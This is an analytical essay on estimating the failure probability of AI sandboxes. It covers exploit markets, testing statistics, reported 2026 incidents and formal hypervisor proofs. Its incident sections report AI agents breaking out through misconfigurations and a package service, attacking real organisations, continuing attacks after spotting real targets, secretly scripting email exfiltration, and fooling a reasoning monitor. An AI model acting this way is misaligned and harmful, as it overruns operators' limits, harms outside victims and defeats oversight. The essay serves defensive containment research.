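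Demand affects prices as much as difficulty does. SecurityWeek once reported that the broker Zerodium had raised its offer for escapes from two common hypervisors to $500,000, up from $100,000 earlier the same year for one of them. That hypervisor can hardly have become five times as hard to break in that time. ForkLog reports that another broker, Crowdfense, currently offers up to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone without the owner noticing. That is 28 times Google's reward for a virtual machine escape, probably because many governments want to read what is on phones. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price, only an expected payoff for whoever uses it. Bounty programs and brokers also buy different things, since a broker usually wants a finished tool that nobody else has.

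The market is thin and secretive too. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) draws on court records, leaked documents, government contracts and brokers' price lists, but contains only about 150 prices. Contests supply some public data. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reports payments of $908,750 for 39 previously unknown faults in the first two days, an average of about $23,000. But Trend Micro says that more contestants than expected withdrew, and declines to guess why. Some may have found that a patch had closed their fault, leaving it worth little, and others may have had a better offer, so the missing prices could be low or high.

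For similar reasons, an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, points out that the developer won't learn of a fault that is worth more on the black market than the reward, or one that its finder prefers to exploit. A contained AI system is an extreme case, since it can't collect a bounty and may have no use for one, and the operator pays for its computing. A bounty is therefore useful to an operator mainly for estimating how much work a break-in takes, and is of little use for predicting whether the system will attempt one.

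### How AI lowers the price

Most published prices reflect the cost of skilled human labour, and AI systems can now do much of that work. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relayed a warning in September that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an AI agent skilled at attacking software, because such machines have a large attack surface. A microVM with few devices should therefore do better, but the fault disclosed in October also affected Vercel's sandboxes, which run on the Firecracker microVM.

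The evidence on containers is more systematic. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that frontier models escaped ordinary containers in a large share of tests. LinuxInsider puts that share at about half for two of the nine models, but its account comes from the founder of a company that sells a competing kind of isolation. More importantly, Rashidi notes that the researchers had deliberately given the containers known kinds of weakness.

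The tests therefore measure how often a model succeeds when there is a weakness to find. To get p, an operator must multiply that rate by the probability that the container has a weakness. If one container in 50 has one, and a model exploits it half the time, p is 1%. An operator who checks the settings carefully can make a weakness much less likely, but has little control over how often a model exploits one, which rises as models improve.

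*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks that improvement. Its researchers estimate how long an expert would take to complete each of a set of hacking tasks, then find the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, they estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, their estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, considerably exceeded both trends.

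The tests are nearly too easy to measure what those two models can do. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so the results understate the models' abilities. In longer exercises with up to 100 million tokens, their performance would probably have kept improving with a higher limit. One long attempt may therefore be more dangerous than 40 short ones that use the same number of tokens, contrary to the simplest version of R(e).

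However, the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and nobody was defending the simulated company networks in AISI's longer exercises. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. A sixfold increase in task length also doesn't mean a break-in costs a sixth as much.

The October fault gives a more direct comparison. Clubic reports that the researchers found it in three days with an automated system that used GPT-5.6 Sol, among other tools, and that queries to the model cost less than $700. Vercel's bounty was more than 70 times that. But the $700 excludes the time of the people who directed the search and checked the results. It also excludes searches that found nothing, which belong in Schechter's expected cost. If only one such search in 20 succeeds, the queries cost just under $14,000 per fault, which is substantial but still well below the bounty.

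Bounty programmes have already changed their rewards in response. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google now pays a base reward of $500 for memory errors in Chrome, and that some rewards are a tenth of what they were. A complete attack on Chrome still earns up to $250,000, and Google has raised its top reward for breaking the security chip in its phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. Ordinary faults are becoming cheap to find, while the hardest attacks remain expensive. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* cites rising prices at the top of the market as evidence that discovery isn't becoming a commodity. AISLE is a security company with an interest in that conclusion. It also attributes an exploit's value to secrecy, so high prices don't necessarily mean that the work is still hard.

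### Whether defenders can get there first

When faults become cheaper to find, the people who maintain the boundary benefit too. If a search that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, they can run it before an attacker does and fix what it finds. An attacker with the same tools would then have to spend more to find a remaining fault. Each fix to shared code such as Linux protects everyone who installs the update. AI is also making machine-checked proofs cheaper, which may help defenders further.

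Some evidence supports this optimistic view. AISI writes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. The fault that earned $250,000 had been in Linux for 16 years, in code that most installations never run. An expert quoted by SC Media expects AI to uncover more faults of that age over the following 12 to 18 months, as it reaches neglected code. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record total of more than $20 million in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million paid to 344. Microsoft attributes the rise partly to AI, though it had also widened the range of faults it pays for.

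Finding a fault doesn't protect anyone until the fault is repaired and the repair is installed. According to The Next Web, Apple limited how many reports a researcher may file because AI-assisted reports had overwhelmed its staff. A security company that had filed 50 reports in three weeks then couldn't promptly report a serious flaw in macOS. After the October fault became public, some hosting companies began restarting their servers to install the fix or set up temporary protection, while Ubuntu was still assessing several of its versions. Meanwhile, an attacker could learn about the fault from the published fix. The security firm zkSecurity argues that most attackers move faster than defenders, and that total losses haven't fallen even though both sides have the new tools. Its evidence covers theft in general, not sandboxes.

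An operator who runs an AI system can stop it when somebody announces a fault in the boundary and restart it after installing the repair. A hosting company can't do this as easily, because it would have to turn its customers away. The operator can also have a model search the boundary for faults before the run, as Anthropic recommends. But the model best able to find them may be the one that the boundary has to contain, and a model with goals of its own could withhold what it found. An older model that the operator trusts more may miss faults that the new one would find.

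## Evidence from testing and from operation

Searching a boundary for faults is one way to gather evidence about p, the probability that containment fails when the system tries to exceed its limits. An operator can also have people review the code and settings, test the boundary with many unusual inputs, hire a team to attack it, or study how it has behaved in use. These methods find different kinds of fault, and only some of them can be used to estimate p.

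### What each kind of check can find

In a review, people or models read the boundary's code and settings to look for mistakes. A reviewer can spot a fault that no ordinary test would trigger, such as a permission check that a program skips while shutting down. Reviews work best on small parts, because one person can read Sandlock's 7,000 lines but nobody can read the whole Linux kernel. A review gives no failure rate, because a reviewer who finds nothing may have missed something. For its chat product, Anthropic concentrated its review on the newer code that its engineers had written around gVisor and seccomp. That was sensible, but the custom proxy in Cowork, which is the same kind of code, later failed.

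Fuzzing means feeding a program many unusual inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a microVM's monitor, for example, a tool inside the guest might send the virtual disk millions of requests with impossible lengths or steps in the wrong order. Many fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter them to make the next batch. A crash often points to a memory error that an attacker could use to escape. Fuzzers can run day and night at little cost, and they try inputs that engineers might not think of.

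Fuzzers are worse at finding faults behind an unlikely condition. If some code runs only when the input contains one particular 64-bit number, a fuzzer that tries a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Some fuzzers avoid this by reading the number from the program's comparisons, but that doesn't help when the program checks a cryptographic signature. A fuzzer also needs a visible symptom, such as a crash, to detect a fault. Nothing crashed when Cowork's proxy let files through to a stranger's account, because the proxy was following its rules.

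In a penetration test, skilled attackers try to get through the boundary within an agreed time and scope. A success proves that a way through exists, and repeating the attack shows how reliably it works. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out secret keys in 24 of 25 repeats. A failed attack is harder to interpret. If a team spends $50,000 worth of effort without getting through, the operator has some evidence that the boundary withstands that much effort, but very little about whether it would withstand $500,000 worth.

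AISI's SandboxEscapeBench automates a narrow kind of penetration test by putting a model in a container and checking whether the model can get out. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container still can't reach real infrastructure. An operator could use the same setup to test its own container settings against a dangerous model, as long as the virtual machine is strong enough to hold the model.

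Operating history records how a boundary performs in real use, including under combinations of settings, users and workloads that no tester would think to arrange. However, only attempts to exceed the limits test the boundary, so the laboratory's 10 million runs a year may provide just 100,000 trials, and the single developer's 5,000 runs may provide 50.

Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for combining different kinds of evidence, under which a claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Suppose the shop claims that its agent can't leak customer records. That claim needs evidence about the kernel, the folder settings and the network filter, so a year of fuzzing the kernel won't establish it if nobody has checked the filter.

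### The rule of three

Clean trials can put an upper limit on p. Containment holds through n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An operator who has seen n attempts and no failure can ask how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if its probability is below 5%, so the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

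Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An operator who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about 3 million attempts with no failure. If one attempt gets through, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4.7 million attempts.

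The costs below use the earlier example of $10 per attempt, and the times assume the laboratory relies on the 100,000 attempts its own agents make each year.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean attempts needed | Cost at $10 each | Time from the laboratory's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | Under 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3 million | 3 years |
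| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30 million | 30 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $300 million | 300 years |

The laboratory needed the last of these to keep its yearly risk of a breach to 1%.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later attempts to get past the boundary. Repeating one failed idea a million times amounts to a single trial, and a million clumsy attempts provide little evidence about whether the boundary would stop a skilled one.

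The boundary has to stay the same too. If researchers change it every week, the laboratory collects only about 1,900 attempts on each version, which supports a claim of about 1 in 640. The operator can carry over some confidence from last week's version if the change was small, but can't use the rule of three to calculate how much.

Finally, the operator has to notice every failure. If the operator notices only a fraction d of them, the trials show only that p × d is below 3/n, and the limit becomes

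p ≈ 3 / (d × n).

Supporting a claimed breach rate of one in a million takes 6 million attempts with no detected breach if monitoring catches half of all breaches, and 30 million if it catches one in ten.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Two papers from 1993 examined this problem for software that lives depend on. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers often require the critical systems of an airliner to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it still takes 34 years.

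Butler and Finelli considered ways to shorten testing. Engineers could repair each fault as testing reveals it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. But the curve would have to extend far beyond the data, where the remaining faults are the ones testing has not triggered. Engineers could instead have separate teams write several versions of the program and multiply the versions' failure probabilities. This is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence takes as long as testing the combined system.

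The same difficulty applies to layers of containment. An operator can show that each of two layers fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts by testing each layer 3,000 times without a failure. Showing by testing that both fail together in fewer than 1 in a million attempts requires 3 million attempts on the pair without a joint failure, because separate tests do not reveal whether a common cause could make both layers fail.

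Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what somebody should believe after a clean test. Suppose an operator starts with no idea of p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the probability of n clean attempts is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of 2n clean attempts is 1/(2n + 1). An operator who has already seen n clean attempts should therefore expect the next n to be clean with probability

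(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

which is about one half. A sandbox that has withstood a million attempts is about as likely as not to fail at least once in the next million. Littlewood and Strigini put the result in terms of time. If all we know about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, there is roughly an even chance that it will run for another t hours.

### What other evidence can add

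Operators usually have some idea of p before they start testing. They may know that thousands of companies use the same hypervisor, that experts have reviewed it, and that attackers have spent years looking for faults in it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such knowledge counts, but argued that to reach extreme confidence after a feasible amount of testing, an operator has to start with confidence that is nearly as extreme.

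Littlewood and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which makes the starting belief explicit and assumes the worst about everything that belief leaves open. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that a boundary has no fault its agents could use, and wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate p is no more than one in a million. The worst assumption about the remaining 10% is that p is just above one in a million, because tests are less likely to detect a failure rate that low than any higher one.

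The odds that the boundary is too weak start at 1 to 9 and must fall to 1 to 19, which is 9/19, or 47%, of their starting value. This takes about 750,000 clean attempts, a quarter of the 3 million that the rule of three requires. If the operator was already 95% sure at the start that the boundary was strong enough, no testing is necessary.

In that last case, the calculation is correct, but most of the confidence comes from the operator's original judgement, which might rest on a careful proof or on a vendor's assurance. The method is useful mainly because it requires the operator to write that judgement down, so others can challenge it.

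Another reply is that most sandboxes don't need to be as reliable as an airliner. If the worst the shop's agent can do is wreck a test database that an engineer can restore in ten minutes, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough, and the shop can test for that rate. Attempts on a sandbox are also easier to automate and run in parallel than flights. The 1993 arguments are therefore strongest against claims in the lower half of the table, which a large laboratory with a dangerous model would want to make.

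Many failures aren't rare. If somebody has left a network connection open, it works every time, so a single attempt to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox reveals the mistake. Most of the failures developers disclosed in 2026 were of this kind.

### The incidents of 2026

The disclosures fall into three groups by what let the system out: a mistake in the settings, a flaw in a service that supports the sandbox, or a failure of the core boundary (the kernel or hypervisor that separates the contained program from everything else).

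Most of the known cases belong to the first group. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises that the company believed were offline. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers, had built the environments. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website from an Irregular environment that was also connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's configuration error in September also belongs to this group.

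The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents belongs to the second group. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and fetches new ones. The agents needed Artifactory to install software, and it was the only route out of the sandbox. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, concludes that the sandbox walls themselves held.

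Miner also describes findings from the company Pillar Security, which examined coding agents from Cursor, OpenAI and Google in July. The agents could stay inside their sandboxes and write something that a trusted program outside would later run. Because these findings came from researchers examining products, they show what was possible, not how often it happened. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) names Google and Meta among the firms that have reported agents going rogue. Such a brief report can't be placed in any of the three groups because it doesn't identify the part that failed.

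Going by the companies' explanations of how the systems first got out, no case belongs in the third group. But the core boundary may have failed later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a section on activity aimed at OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents came back and took control of a large part of that infrastructure.

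### How long the failures went unnoticed

The table also includes a set of tests at AISI in which the internet connection was deliberate and agents misused it.

| Case | Cause | When it happened | When the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Mistake in the settings | January 2026 | August |
| Three other Claude models | Mistake in the settings | From April | 24 July |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Flaw in a supporting service | 11 to 13 July | 19 July |
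| Agents at AISI | Internet access left on deliberately | 25 to 28 July | 28 July |

Anthropic found its first three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old records. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either. Its first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case. That case was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. In seven months, the laboratory with 10 million runs a year would complete nearly 6 million runs, and its record would still appear clean.

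In the OpenAI case, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion first. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems three days later. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. In all these cases, d was clearly well below 1.

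Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its first three cases. It reports that monitors able to block an action as it happens catch such behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Green's worry about warden models that adopt the point of view of the agents they guard also applies here.

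The companies have also changed their first explanations. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI first described an internal evaluation in July, but Miner notes that its later timeline begins with training runs in May. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review doesn't establish when the trouble started.

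### What 141,006 runs can show

Anthropic's first search is unusual because the total number of runs reviewed is known. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500.

The six runs are not independent, because four were repeats of one exercise in which the model attacked the same organisation each time. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,000. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the incidents were unrelated, and all three involved the same partner and the same kind of mistake.

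The larger problem is that the rate combines the probability that a run had a working internet connection with the probability that the model used the connection to attack somebody. If the connection was open in 1% of the runs, or 1,410 of them, the models attacked a real target in 1 of every 235 runs in which they could. If it was open in every run, they did so in 1 of every 23,500. The six runs fit either case, so an operator can't use the rate to predict how a model will behave on a machine with an open connection.

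The rate depends heavily on the denominator. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious. They involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than 1 in 23,500, even though the models and sandboxes are the same, because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no reason to attack anything.

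The wider scan provides some reassurance that similar cases are not common across the company's other work. But it can't provide a value for p, because no working barrier separated the models from the internet in any of the four cases. Anthropic writes that Claude did not deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of the first three.

### Tests that measure attempts

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests that come closer to measuring q, the probability that the system tries to exceed its limits in one run. AISI ran seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

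The agents had no instructions on how they could use the internet, so only AISI's intentions determined which activity counted as permitted. The result therefore measures how often agents went beyond what their operators wanted, not how well a barrier would have stopped them. AISI found no evidence of real harm and gives much of the credit for this to alert outsiders, such as the software maintainer who refused the harmful code.

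The rate varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs came from Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested 43 times, a rate of 21%. The tenth came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI tested 35 times, a rate of 3%. The other five models had no such runs in 44 attempts, but by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as 7%.

AISI also reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. With 122 runs, that is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.5%. This upper bound assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not entirely so, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. An error in the instructions also led some agents to believe that they couldn't finish the task within its limits, though others misbehaved even when they could have finished it within them.

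AISI concedes that it accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Its clean record with those earlier models was much weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than about the models themselves.

OpenAI's Hugging Face case is at the opposite extreme, because the company wanted its agents to attack. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* quotes OpenAI saying the evaluation prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had told the agents to attack targets inside the test, not the sandbox, but a company that runs such a test should expect q to be high and plan a boundary that can withstand many skilled attacks.

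O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe the Anthropic test in which models varied about fortyfold. They designed it to measure q on its own, and placed something useful just outside each weakened sandbox. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* explains that each of the 26 sandboxes had an easily found mistake or flaw, so the result depended on whether the model used it. Six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios.

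Recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios. The value of q for a recent model depends on how the operator defines an attempt. It is at least 20% if looking outside counts, but under 2% if only misuse of what the model finds there counts.

Siren also shows that operators can reduce q with little effort by describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions. When the researchers did this, the recent models went outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, though Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. The models may be less cautious than these results suggest, because the recent ones mentioned the possibility of a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers don't know how much of the models' caution came from suspecting one.

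A model's q varies with the situation. Mythos 5 acted improperly in 21% of its runs at AISI and in 26% of the Siren scenarios. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

A single good outcome is weak evidence too. In one of Anthropic's original cases, an unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When the company reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

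Hindustan Times reports a disclosure from 18 November that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person, but never ran them. An operator who counts only blocked or successful actions would not record this. For estimating q, it would be safer to count it as a near miss, because the agent had completed everything except the last step.

### Which parts fail

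Anthropic says the standard parts of its sandboxes held up while the code it wrote itself failed. This claim is more specific than any of these rates. If it holds generally, operators should use mature isolation tools and spend most of their effort checking what they build around them.

Other flaws in Anthropic's products support the claim. Three of the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Anthropic had written the start-up process that allowed this. The incidents at Irregular support the claim less clearly, because the fault was in the settings, not in any program. But settings are always home-made, in the sense that nobody else has tested that particular combination.

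The Hugging Face case supports only half of the claim. According to Miner, the core isolation held, but the part that failed was an off-the-shelf product that many companies use. Like Anthropic's proxy, it sat between the sandbox and the outside world and had to let some traffic through while refusing the rest. That job requires interpreting complicated requests from an untrusted program. A better version of Anthropic's rule might be that the parts that connect a sandbox to the outside are more likely to fail than the parts that isolate it, whoever made them.

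Agents could also leave messages for one another through the same package service, so a single component gave them a way out and a way to cooperate. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

The evidence that mature isolation is dependable is weaker than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say how many skilled attempts its hypervisors and filters have withstood, so the rule of three can't be used to bound their failure rate. Its four disclosed incidents probably involved almost no such attempts, because an agent that finds an open network connection has no reason to look for a fault in the kernel. An operator may therefore see the first serious attempts on the core boundary only after closing the easier exits.

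Outside researchers have found faults in the core, including the two in Linux for which they received bounties in July and October. The July fault had existed for 16 years, and an operator who relied only on operating history would have counted all of those years as clean.

Checking the connecting parts and the settings takes little effort, and the record gives good reason to do it. Anthropic says validating every route to the internet before its tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. An operator can automate a connection test and repeat it before every run, which also catches changes made since the last one. No comparable test exists for the core boundary, because an operator can't try every sequence of system calls or every request to a virtual device.

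## Formal proofs of isolation

Formal verification can cover every sequence of requests to a boundary with a machine-checked proof, the same kind an agent might supply with a patch. Engineers write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which checks each step. If the proof assistant accepts the steps, people don't need to read them, but someone still has to read the claim they prove.

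*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026, translated from a 2012 survey) describes the usual method, in which engineers treat the operating system as an abstract machine that moves between states and prove that it can never reach a bad one. Kit, the first kernel whose code researchers verified directly, had only about 300 lines of code and was written for an imaginary computer.

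### A proof with two guests and four pages

Suppose a hypervisor runs two guests, A and B, on a machine with four pages of memory. A page is a fixed-size block, usually 4 KB, and hypervisors allocate memory in whole pages. For each guest, the hypervisor keeps a table of the pages that guest can reach, and the processor blocks access to all others. The hypervisor can also mark a page as "shared". At the start, A can reach pages 1 and 4, B can reach page 2, page 3 is free, and no page is marked.

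The specification describes this state and the four operations that can change it. The property to prove is an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Here the invariant is that any page both guests can reach has the shared mark. If R_A and R_B are the sets of pages that A and B can reach, and S is the set of marked pages, then

R_A ∩ R_B ⊆ S.

The invariant holds at the start because no page is in both tables. The engineer then has to show that no operation can break it.

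| Operation | What the hypervisor does | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Give a page to a guest | Refuses if either guest can reach the page; otherwise adds it to the guest's table | Only one guest can reach the page |
| Share a page | Refuses if the guest that asks can't reach the page; otherwise marks it, then adds it to the other guest's table | Both guests can reach the page, but it has the mark |
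| Stop sharing a page | Removes the page from the other guest's table, then clears the mark | At most one guest can reach the page |
| Take a page back | Refuses if the page has the mark; otherwise removes it from the guest's table | Neither guest gains a page |

A refused request changes nothing, and an operation can affect only the page named in the request. By induction, the invariant therefore holds after any number of operations in any order.

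Suppose a programmer forgets half of the third operation, so that the hypervisor clears the mark but leaves the page in both tables. The engineer can't complete the proof for that operation, and the step that fails points to the missing line. A tester would find the mistake only by trying to read a page after the sharing had ended.

With four pages, a computer could check every case. Each page is either in A's table or not, in B's table or not, and marked or not, which gives 8 combinations per page and 8⁴, or 4,096, states in total. A machine with 4 GB of memory has about a million pages, which gives far too many states to check one by one. But the argument in the table doesn't depend on the number of pages, so the proof is no longer for a million pages than for four.

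The example leaves out a second invariant that a real proof needs, which is that no guest can reach the memory holding the hypervisor's tables. If B could write to its own table, it could add page 4 itself. Real proofs need many invariants of this kind, and finding the right set is much of the work.

### From the specification to the code

So far the proof is about sets of pages, but a processor works with bits. Suppose the code stores each table as four bits, one per page, so that A's table is 1001 and B's is 0100. A refinement proof connects the two descriptions. The engineer defines which arrangement of bits corresponds to which state of the specification, then proves that if the code and the specification start in corresponding states and perform the same operation, they finish in corresponding states.

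When the hypervisor gives page 3 to B, the specification adds 3 to B's set, so the code has to change 0100 to 0110. An off-by-one error could produce 0101 instead, which would give B access to A's page 4, and the refinement proof would fail. If the proof succeeds for every operation, the invariant that the engineer proved for the sets also holds for the bits.

Engineers often build these proofs in several layers. For seL4, a small kernel whose verification later projects took as a model, they proved that the C code matches a detailed, executable specification, and that this specification matches a more abstract one. A later proof extended the chain to the compiled program, so that a compiler error could not undermine the result.

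Code that passes this test is functionally correct, which means it does what the specification requires for every permitted input and state. Engineers usually write each operation's requirement as a contract, {P} C {Q}, meaning that if condition P holds before code C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. For an operation that gives page p to guest g, P might be that p is a number from 1 to 4. Q would be that g can reach p if p was free, and that everything else is unchanged.

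To prove a contract, a tool can work backwards from Q and calculate the least that must be true before each instruction for Q to hold when the code finishes. Before an instruction that adds x and y, for example, their sum must be small enough to store. The engineer then shows that P guarantees the condition calculated for the first instruction. Some contracts also require the code to finish, which rules out crashes and endless loops.

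### Why a correct hypervisor can still leak

Suppose guest A has a password in page 4 of memory. The hypervisor takes the page back and gives it to guest B with the password still in it. The invariant that only one guest can reach a page at any time held throughout, and the code did what the specification required. The specification was insecure because it did not require the hypervisor to erase a page before reusing it.

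Noninterference is the property that rules this out. Take two states of the whole machine, s and t, that look the same to B because B's registers, table and readable pages are identical in both. A's private data may differ. Noninterference requires that every operation leave them looking the same to B:

if s ≈ t, then step(s) ≈ step(t),

where ≈ means "looks the same to B". Let page 4 contain 7 in state s and 9 in state t. B can't see the difference while the page belongs to A. After the hypervisor moves the page without erasing it, B sees 7 in one case and 9 in the other, so the proof fails. If the hypervisor writes zeros to the page first, B sees the same thing in both cases.

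A program can leak a secret without copying it. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a machine with one public and one private register. A program reads the private register and, depending on its value, sets the public one to 1. An observer who sees only the public register then learns something about the private one. The definition counts this as a leak too, because two machines that looked the same to the observer now look different.

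The same idea works in the other direction for integrity. A's data is intact if nothing B does to its own memory can change it.

Strict noninterference would forbid the shared pages in the example, since B can see whatever A writes there. Practical proofs therefore allow stated exceptions. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) let a guest send encrypted data through a device it doesn't trust, and prove that no other information gets out. Somebody still has to decide which exceptions are acceptable, because the proof doesn't establish that.

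Li and colleagues also show how an ordinary refinement proof can miss a leak that lasts an instant. To give B page 3, faulty code might first enter page 4, which belongs to A, in B's table and immediately correct it to page 3. The final table is right, so the code passes a proof that compares only the states before and after. But if B is running on a second processor, it can read A's page between the two writes. The hypervisor's lock on the table doesn't prevent this, because the processor's memory hardware doesn't check the lock. Li and colleagues therefore used a stricter form of refinement that keeps such intermediate steps visible.

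Their experience suggests this isn't a minor worry. Most of the bugs they found in their first version turned up while they were proving noninterference. Proving functional correctness had not revealed these bugs because the specification allowed them.

### Three proofs and their cost

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. In 2009 it became the first general-purpose kernel with a formal proof of correctness. It has 8,700 lines of C, and Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the size of its refinement proofs as about 165,000 lines. With frameworks, libraries and generated proofs, the total was some 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Researchers later added proofs of noninterference.

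Li and colleagues put the human effort at ten person-years, while *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it at about 20. The lower figure probably leaves out general tools that the team had to build first. If a verification engineer costs $200,000 a year, the proof cost $2 million to $4 million, or about $230 to $460 per line of C, which is too expensive for anyone to verify the Linux kernel.

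Li and colleagues at Columbia University built SeKVM, a version of the KVM hypervisor whose isolation can be proved without verifying all of its code. By their count, KVM and the Linux kernel around it come to more than two million lines. They moved the part that controls access to guests' memory and registers into a core of 3,800 lines, under 0.2% of the total, and gave it higher privileges than everything else. They then proved that the rest, including the host's Linux kernel, could not read or change a guest's private data even if it was hostile. This took two person-years, or about $105 per line of the core at a salary of $200,000. They report only modest slowdowns on real applications.

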